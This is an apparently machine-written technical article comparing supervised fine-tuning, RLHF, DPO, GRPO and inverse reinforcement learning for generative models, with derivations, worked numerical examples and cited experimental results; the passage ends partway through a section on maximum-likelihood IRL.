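# Inverse reinforcement learning compared with reward models and direct preference optimisation for fine-tuning generative models

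## What does each family of methods learn from, and what does it optimise?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a generative model after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text or an image model learns to reproduce pictures. Pretraining alone does not make a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, answered in two sentences.

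All these methods train a generative model using some evidence of what a good output is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs, to comparisons between outputs, and then train the generative model to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the generative model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses examples of good output instead of comparisons, and infers a reward under which those examples score higher than the alternatives. The methods are more closely related than they look, and much of the connection comes from a single formula for the best policy under a penalised reward.

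### The model as a policy, and what it can learn from

A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given a prompt. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the output and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability. A language model builds $y$ one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole output is a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this product in reinforcement learning terms, with the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps, fit the same description, with each denoising step as an action (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*).

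In reinforcement learning, a chess program gets its reward from the rules of chess. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that text generation has known states, actions and transitions (each new token is added to the end of the text), but no rule that supplies a reward. Developers have to get the reward from data.

The methods learn from three kinds of data: expert demonstrations, preference pairs and scores. An expert demonstration is an output taken as good for its prompt, whether written by a person or produced by a stronger model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration advises a polite acknowledgement with a reason, and drafts one. A preference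 pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the better one. In the student example, the worse output is a curt suggestion to say "you were busy". A score is a number attached to a single output. It may come from a reward model or from a verifier, a program or rule that checks whether an output is correct, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

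These forms also differ in how much effort they take. People often find it easier to compare two outputs than to write a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as a reason the field moved towards preferences. Verifiers take little effort to run, but they exist only where correctness can be checked.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to give expert demonstrations high likelihood. If $\pi_E$ stands for the distribution from which the demonstrations come, and $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy, the objective is

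$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, now on chosen examples. It also has a second reading, as the minimisation of a distance between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric: swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the value. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives the link to SFT in one line. For any prompt,

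$$-\sum_y \pi_E(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+H(\pi_E),$$

where $H(\pi_E)$ is the entropy of the expert distribution. Training cannot change the entropy, so SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which the literature calls the forward KL.

The direction matters because the average runs over the expert's outputs. The loss is large when the policy gives very low probability to something the expert produces. An output the expert would never produce is not in that average, so it loses probability only because probabilities must add up to one. SFT therefore raises the probability of good outputs but has no term that lowers the probability of any particular bad one.

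Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of quality. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations and found that the loss on held-out data began to rise after one pass through the dataset. They trained for 16 passes anyway because human ratings of the outputs kept improving.

### The best policy under a KL-penalised reward

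Suppose now that a reward $r(x,y)$ is available, from whatever source. Maximising it alone is risky. A learned reward is accurate only near the outputs on which developers trained it, and a policy that chases it freely can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy away from a frozen starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

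$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. This problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues derive it in a few steps. Divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum, and write out the KL term:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

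Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log\exp(r/\beta)$, it can move inside the logarithm, where the denominator becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. That product is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over outputs. Dividing by its sum makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

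We now minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two arguments are equal. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, renormalised.

For example, if a prompt has three possible outputs with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy under the penalised objective with $\beta=1$ gives them probabilities of about 18%, 29% and 53%. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives the last output more than 99.99%. An output with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, so the penalised objective can only reweight outputs the reference model can already produce.

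Maximising reward under this penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is a reverse KL because the policy comes first. This divergence is averaged over the policy's own outputs, so bad outputs that the policy produces count directly against it. SFT and penalised reinforcement learning can therefore both be seen as distribution matching, but they match different targets and use opposite directions of the KL divergence.

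The derivation also applies outside text generation. Uehara and colleagues give the same objective and exponential solution for diffusion models, with rewards such as an aesthetic score for images. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to economists' models of discrete choice, where the penalty may represent a decision maker's limited capacity to process information.

The formula for the optimum does not by itself give a practical way to sample from it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ outputs of just ten tokens. The methods below differ largely in how they avoid computing $Z(x)$ exactly.

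### From preferences to a reward: RLHF

To get a reward out of preference pairs one needs a model of how people choose. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With a reward gap of 0, each output wins half the time. With a gap of 1 the better output wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. The formula follows if each person perceives the true reward plus random noise, drawn separately for each output from a Gumbel distribution. Human judgements certainly contain some noise, since the labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues trained agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The model uses only gaps, so adding the same constant to the reward of every output for a prompt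 does not change its predictions. Preference data therefore cannot be used to determine that constant, and DPO depends on this fact.

RLHF applies the model in two stages, usually after a round of SFT. Christiano and colleagues developed the approach in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. Its best-known application to language is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned to follow instructions.

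In the first stage developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$ to the pairs by maximum likelihood. With $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and every two outputs in a ranking formed a comparison pair. The reward model began as a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced, so that it produced one number instead of a next token. It had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training larger reward models could be unstable.

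The second stage maximises the KL-penalised objective with $r_\phi$ as the reward. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 further prompts and no further labels, because the policy generated the outputs and the reward model scored them. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

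The second stage cannot use ordinary gradient descent on the reward, because choosing a token is a discrete step through which no gradient passes. Policy-gradient methods sample outputs from the policy, score them, and then raise the log probability of the outputs that did better than some baseline and lower that of the rest. The update has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

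where the advantage $A$ is the score minus the baseline. Training of this kind is on-policy: its samples come from the current policy and not from a fixed dataset. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy and which learns its baseline with another network, the value model, typically about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. It draws a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a verifier gives 1 to one output in a group of four and 0 to the others, the correct output gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches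 the policy nothing.

The DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 outputs per question and scored them with a trained reward model. When developers replace the reward model with a verifier, the procedure is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

*DeepSeekMath* also puts SFT into this scheme. SFT is the same kind of update, but someone else supplies the outputs and every token has a coefficient of 1. Because no coefficient is negative, SFT doesn't penalise bad outputs.

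### DPO: reading the reward off the policy

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop both the reward model and the sampling. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the best policy for a reward. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which the best policy changes the probability of an output. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy is best:

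$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is still there, and still impossible to compute. But Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards, and both outputs in a preference pair answer the same prompt. Each reward therefore contains the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\rho^*(y_w)}{\rho^*(y_l)}.$$

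The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can report. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, which turns $\rho^*$ into $\rho_\theta$, and this gap into the reward-model loss, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

The implicit reward of an output $y$ is $\beta\log\rho_\theta(y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The term $Z(x)$ cancels only when we compare outputs that share a prompt, so a score for a single output would still contain it.

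The gradient raises the log probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, with a larger weight the more the implicit reward favours the wrong output. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the predicted preference is 50% for every pair. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred output and halving that of the other raises the predicted preference only to 53%. Reaching 73% requires the ratio of their probabilities to grow about 22,000-fold. Because the probability of an output is a product over its tokens, a rise of 5% per token over 200 tokens is enough.

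In principle, DPO loses no generality by skipping the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that its implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every output some probability. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the policy is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$ and the preference pairs determine the reward. With a finite, fixed dataset, however, the two procedures can produce different policies.

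DPO took some months to be adopted; according to Lambert, no influential model used it until late 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Developers now combine the methods more often than they choose between them. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe for language models as SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert divides the field into SFT, preference fine-tuning and RLVR. Zhao and colleagues note that some variants of DPO now collect new pairs from the current policy during training.

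IRL learns only from expert demonstrations, the same data SFT uses, and infers a reward that scores the demonstrations higher than the alternatives. The data contains no outputs labelled as worse, so IRL has to supply its own negative examples. For generative models, these are usually samples from the policy itself.

| Method | Data needed | Models trained | Fresh samples during training |
|---|---|---|---|
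| SFT | Expert demonstrations | Policy | No |
| RLHF | Preference pairs, further prompts | Reward model, then policy (with PPO, a value model too) | Yes |
| RLVR with GRPO | Prompts and a verifier | Policy | Yes |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Policy | No, in the standard form |
| IRL | Expert demonstrations | Policy, in many forms a reward model too | Yes, in most forms |

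## How can a reward be inferred from good examples alone?

Researchers first posed IRL as a problem about agents in general. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner sees what an expert does and has to find a reward $r$ under which no policy does better:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

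Far too many rewards make the expert's policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does, because every policy then earns the same amount, even one that writes gibberish. So does any other constant reward. Even an informative reward is never the only one, since doubling it leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the others. Later methods differ mainly in how they choose the reward.

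SFT avoids the problem by copying the expert directly. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of motorway driving to argue for learning the reward instead. Repeating an expert's exact movements would fail because the traffic is different each time, but the expert's trade-offs between speed, distance and lane would still apply. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could write those trade-offs down.

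### The widest margin

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r=w\cdot f$, with unknown weights $w$. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second might record whether it is in the middle lane. The expected reward of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's average feature vector. Abbeel and Ng add up the features along the drive and discount later ones, but for a text or an image, $f$ can describe the finished output. Averaging the features over the demonstrations gives an estimate of the expert's vector, $\mu_E$, without any knowledge of the reward.

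If a policy's average features lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its expected reward lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1, because

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|.$$

So a policy can perform as well as the expert even if nobody ever finds the true weights. The max-margin algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and builds up a list of alternatives:

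1. Fit a reward. Find the weights under which the expert beats its closest rival on the list by as much as possible:
$$\max_{\|w\|\le 1}\;\min_{j}\;w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu_j).$$
2. Stop if this margin is at most $\epsilon$.
3. Otherwise run reinforcement learning to get the best policy for the fitted reward.
4. Add that policy to the list and go back to step 1.

The length of $w$ is limited because otherwise doubling the weights would double the margin. Step 1 is the calculation behind a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the expert.

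As an example of one round, suppose the task is answering emails, and the two features record whether a reply is polite and whether it gives a reason. The expert does each in 90% of replies, so $\mu_E=(0.9,\,0.9)$. Policy A is blunt, with $(0.3,\,0.9)$, and policy B is polite but vague, with $(0.9,\,0.1)$. Subtracting these from $\mu_E$ gives $(0.6,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.8)$, so the expert beats A by $0.6w_1$ and B by $0.8w_2$. The margin is the smaller of these two amounts. With all the weight on politeness, the expert beats A by 0.6 but ties with B, so the margin is 0. With equal weights of 0.71, the expert beats A by 0.42 and B by 0.57, so the margin is 0.42. The margin is largest when the two amounts are equal, which together with $w_1^2+w_2^2=1$ gives $w=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and a margin of 0.48.

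The policy step then finds the best policy for this reward. Suppose replies must be short, and this policy, C, is always polite but gives a reason only 80% of the time. C scores 1.28 against the expert's 1.26. The optimised policy can never score below the expert, because the expert's behaviour is one of the options. C scores higher here because the fitted reward overvalued politeness. With C added to the list, the widest margin is only 0.085, and almost all the weight moves to giving reasons.

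| | Polite | Gives a reason | Score with weights (0.80, 0.60) | Score with weights (0.14, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Policy A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Policy B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Policy C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.93 |

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of features and to $1/\epsilon^2$. At that point, at least one policy on the list comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert's performance, whatever the expert's true weights are, though the fitted weights may still be wrong. A person can pick from the list, or the developer can mix the policies so that their average features come close to $\mu_E$.

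They also give a simpler version that needs no support vector machine. Its first weight vector is $\mu_E$ minus the starting policy's features. Starting from A, that would be $(0.6,\,0)$, which rewards only politeness and so scores B the same as the expert. The earlier policies therefore have to stay in the calculation. Both versions need a full run of reinforcement learning in every round, which is practical on a small grid but takes a great deal of computation for a large generative model.

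### Margins that grow with the error, and the hinge loss

The loop above treats all alternatives alike, whether they are near-copies of the expert's behaviour or disasters. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, who worked on route planning for outdoor robots, made the required margin depend on the alternative. Write $L(y,y_E)$ for how far a path $y$ departs from the expert's path $y_E$, for example the number of map cells it visits that the expert avoided. The reward should satisfy

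$$w\cdot f(y_E)\;\ge\;w\cdot f(y)+L(y,y_E)\quad\text{for every path }y.$$

A reward of zero everywhere now fails, because it gives the expert's path no margin over a different path. Among the weights that meet the margin requirement, the method favours the smallest.

Often no weights satisfy every constraint, so the method charges for the shortfall. This charge is the hinge loss. For one demonstration, one alternative and a required margin $m$, it is

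$$\max\big(0,\;m-[\,r(y_E)-r(y)\,]\big).$$

With a margin of $m=1$, a reward gap of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6. Any gap of 1 or more gives a loss of zero, so the pair stops influencing the reward. The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, and at a gap of 3 it is still about 0.05.

At each step, Ratliff and colleagues search for the path that most violates the constraint, which is the one with the highest sum of reward and $L$. They then shift the weights towards the features of the expert's path and away from those of the path they found. In one experiment, they trained the planner separately on two example paths over the same map, one that kept to the road and one that suggested a robot trying to stay out of sight. On a different part of the map, the planner then produced routes similar in kind to the example it was trained on.

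### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the expert is imperfect, there may be no reward that makes the demonstrations both optimal and better than everything else by a clear margin. Their data came from taxi drivers, who do not always take the best route.

They model the expert as random, with better behaviour more likely. Many distributions have the same average features as the demonstrations. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out of these, which has no preferences beyond the ones the features require. When actions have predictable results, as they do in text generation, that distribution is

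$$P_w(y)=\frac{e^{w\cdot f(y)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{y'}e^{w\cdot f(y')}.$$

This is again the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives every output the same probability. A poor demonstration is unlikely under this policy but still possible.

Ziebart and colleagues fit the weights by maximum likelihood. The log probability of a demonstration is $w\cdot f(y_E)-\log Z(w)$, and differentiating $\log Z(w)$ gives the average features under $P_w$. The gradient is therefore

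$$\nabla_w=\mu_E-\mu(P_w),$$

or expert features minus policy features. If the current weights produced replies like policy A's, the gradient would be $(0.6,\,0)$ and the weight on politeness would rise. A reward of zero makes all outputs equally likely, so it survives only if the demonstrations have the same average features as random output. A constant added to every reward still cancels, as it does in Bradley–Terry.

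The same derivation works when the reward is a neural network $r_\phi$ instead of a weighted sum:

$$\nabla_\phi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big].$$

Training raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of outputs that are likely under the current reward. Maximum-likelihood IRL for language models starts from the gradient that makes these two changes.

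The taxi data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers around Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments with 22 features. On 7,403 held-out trips, the maximum-entropy model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 46.6% and 43.1% for the other two methods. These improvements are statistically significant but modest, and the fastest-route method achieved most of the accuracy without learning a reward.

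On a road map, $Z$ can be computed by working backwards from the destination. Text offers no such shortcut. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, describe a way round this called guided cost learning, which estimates $Z$ from the samples of a second model $q$:

$$Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{e^{r(y)}}{q(y)}\right].$$

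The estimate is poor if $q$ rarely produces the outputs with high reward. Guided cost learning therefore trains $q$ to earn a high reward while keeping its entropy high, and adds the demonstrations to the samples from $q$. The best $q$ is proportional to $e^{r}$, so the trained sampler is also the policy that the developer wanted.

### A discriminator as the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask why one should learn a reward at all if the goal is a policy. They show that fitting a reward and then optimising a policy against it amounts to solving a single problem:

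$$\min_\pi\;\max_r\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\psi(r)\Big\}-H(\pi).$$

The reward widens the gap between expert and policy, the policy closes it, and $\psi$ is a penalty that limits which rewards are allowed. With no penalty, the solution reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, which is useless with a finite set of demonstrations because the policy would avoid every situation they happen to miss. If the penalty allows only weighted sums of features with $\|w\|\le1$, the gap becomes the distance between $\mu_E$ and $\mu(\pi)$, which Abbeel and Ng's loop reduces. But such a policy imitates well only if the features are good.

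Ho and Ermon choose a penalty that allows much more flexible rewards and turns the inner problem into classification. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an output came from the expert and not from the policy, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}[\log D(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log(1-D(y))].$$

The algorithm draws samples from the policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, then takes one policy-gradient step with $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, and repeats. Taking single steps avoids a full run of reinforcement learning for every new reward. (Ho and Ermon apply $D$ to single actions and define it the other way round, as the probability that the policy was the source.)

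Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which became popular for making images, use the same adversarial training. A generator produces samples, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. In imitation learning, the policy is the generator and the demonstrations are the real data.

The best possible discriminator for a given policy is $D=\pi_E/(\pi_E+\pi)$. If the expert gives an output a probability of 3% and the policy gives it 1%, then $D=0.75$ and the reward is about 1.39. Once the policy matches the expert, $D$ is ½ and the reward is about 0.69 for every output. The discriminator can guide training, but if training fully succeeds, the final reward no longer separates good outputs from bad.

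Finn and colleagues avoid this by building the policy's own probability into the discriminator, so that its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)}=r(y)-\log Z-\log\pi(y).$$

The discriminator is now optimal when $e^{r}/Z$ equals the expert's distribution, whatever the policy is, so the reward still describes the expert's distribution after training. They prove that a GAN with this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning. The generator's loss in their version is the average of the negative log-odds over its own samples, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi(y)-r(y)]+\log Z$, and minimising it maximises expected reward plus entropy. The construction requires a model whose output probabilities can be computed, as they can for language models.

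Ho and Ermon tested their method on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies optimised for the true reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, the method scored at least 0.7 in almost every setting on the harder tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while supervised copying never scored above 0.6. On a simple reaching task, however, supervised copying needed fewer demonstrations. The method also needed about as many samples from the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, so it reduces the need for demonstrations but not for computation.

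### An early transfer to text

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied max-margin IRL to paraphrasing. A small recurrent network, the generator, writes the paraphrase, and a separate network, the evaluator, scores how well two sentences match in meaning. They first trained the generator on human paraphrases by maximum likelihood, then fine-tuned it by policy gradient with the evaluator's score as the reward.

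They trained the evaluator in two ways. With labelled examples of both paraphrases and non-paraphrases, it is an ordinary classifier. With only human paraphrases, it learns by IRL and uses the generator's sentences as the worse alternative. For an input $x$, a human reference $y_E$ and a generated sentence $y$, the evaluator $M$ minimises the hinge loss

$$\max\big(0,\;1-\zeta-[\,M(x,y_E)-M(x,y)\,]\big),\qquad \zeta=\text{ROUGE-L}(y,y_E).$$

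ROUGE-L measures word overlap from 0 to 1, using the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both sentences, with gaps allowed. So the required margin, $1-\zeta$, is 1 for a sentence that shares nothing with the reference and 0 for an exact copy. This applies Ratliff and colleagues' idea, using lack of overlap as the measure of error.

Suppose the evaluator gives the reference 0.9 and the generated sentence 0.6, a gap of 0.3. If the overlap is 0.8, the required margin is 0.2 and the loss is zero. With a fixed margin of 1, the loss would be 0.7, and training would keep pushing apart the scores of two nearly identical sentences. The evaluator would have to rely on trivial differences in wording, and the generator would lose reward for sentences almost as good as the reference. The shrinking margin matters more as training goes on, because the two networks train in alternation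 and the generated sentences get closer to the references.

Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, however. Li and colleagues give the example of "what is the distance between Sun and Earth", a correct paraphrase that scores badly against the reference "how many miles is it from Earth to Sun". The longest common sequence is two words, which makes $\zeta$ about 0.24 and the required margin about 0.76. The loss therefore pushes the evaluator to give a good answer a lower score because its wording differs from the reference.

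The evaluator's scores drift as it learns, so Li and colleagues replaced them with ranks within each batch. They also first trained the evaluator on pairs in which the human had changed little, then gradually added harder ones. Without this ordering, the IRL version did no better than reinforcement learning with a ROUGE score as the reward.

The table gives results on 50,000 pairs of questions from Quora and 110,000 pairs from Twitter. BLEU is another measure of overlap with the reference, and human assessors rated relevance on a scale of 1 to 5.

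| Generator training | Negative examples for the evaluator | BLEU, Quora | BLEU, Twitter | Human relevance, Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | No evaluator | 30.0 | 40.4 | 2.34 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE | No evaluator | 32.5 | 42.7 | 2.58 |
| Classifier as reward | Labelled non-paraphrases | 35.8 | 44.7 | 3.20 |
| IRL | Generated sentences | 34.8 | 45.7 | 2.80 |

On Quora, IRL achieved about four-fifths of the classifier's improvement over maximum likelihood in BLEU, but only about half in human ratings of relevance. The human ratings deserve more weight than BLEU because the IRL margin also depends on word overlap. On an easier split of the Quora data with 100,000 training pairs, assessors rated the two methods almost equally for relevance, at 4.07 and 4.08. Quora's labelled non-paraphrases are unusually useful for training the classifier because many look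 like paraphrases but differ in meaning, such as "are analogue clocks better than digital" and "is analogue better than digital". Nothing made the generator especially likely to produce such near misses. On Twitter, where the classifier was trained on only 50,000 labelled pairs, IRL did better.

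## When does inverse reinforcement learning reduce to DPO or to supervised fine-tuning?

Maximum-entropy IRL chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) apply the same principle to language models under the name maximum-likelihood IRL. They argue that learning a reward from the demonstrations gives a better model than SFT does. But SFT also maximises the demonstrations' likelihood, so the two methods can differ only in which policies they allow and how they search among them.

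### Maximum-likelihood IRL

Li and colleagues set one optimisation problem inside another, which makes this a bilevel problem. The inner problem finds the best policy for a given reward under the usual KL penalty. The outer problem adjusts the reward until that policy gives the demonstrations high likelihood:

$$\max_\phi\;\ell(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{y_E\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y_E\mid x)\big],$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

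The inner problem has the same exponential solution as in RLHF, so the log-likelihood of a demonstration is

$$\log\pi_\phi(y_E\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_E\mid x)+\frac{r_\phi(x,y_E)}{\beta}-\log Z_\phi(x).$$

The reference model's term does not depend on the reward. The term $\log Z_\phi$ equals the highest value that any policy can reach in the inner problem, divided by $\beta$. Writing it as a search over policies gives the minimax form:

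$$\max_\phi\;\min_\pi\;\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\phi]\Big)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is Ho and Ermon's adversarial problem with a KL penalty in place of the entropy term.

The gradient for the reward is the one that Ziebart and colleagues found, demonstrations minus samples, divided by $\beta$. The reward of each output equals $\beta\log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_\phi$. The $Z_\phi$ terms cancel, as they do in DPO, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does not depend on $\phi$, which leaves

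$$\nabla_\phi\,\ell=\mathbb{E}_{y_E\sim\pi_E}\big[\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y_E\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big].$$

So training should raise the log probability of the demonstration and lower that of the generated sample. Li and colleagues build two algorithms on this. Reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT) keeps an explicit reward model:

1. Draw an output from the current policy for each prompt.
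2. Take several gradient steps on the reward model, raising the scores of the demonstrations and lowering the scores of the generated samples.
3. Use reinforcement learning to move the policy towards the best one for the new reward.
4. Repeat with fresh samples.

In their experiments, they ran these steps only once, training the reward model on the whole dataset before updating the policy. Run that way, RFT is RLHF with demonstrations as the preferred outputs and the model's own samples as the rejected ones.

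They compared RFT with SFT on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model already fine-tuned on the preferred outputs from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used an existing reward model to select the 10,000 highest-scoring demonstrations, then trained on those with each method. RFT's outputs scored higher, but the same reward model was used to grade them, so the result mainly shows that RFT picked up more of what that reward model scores highly.

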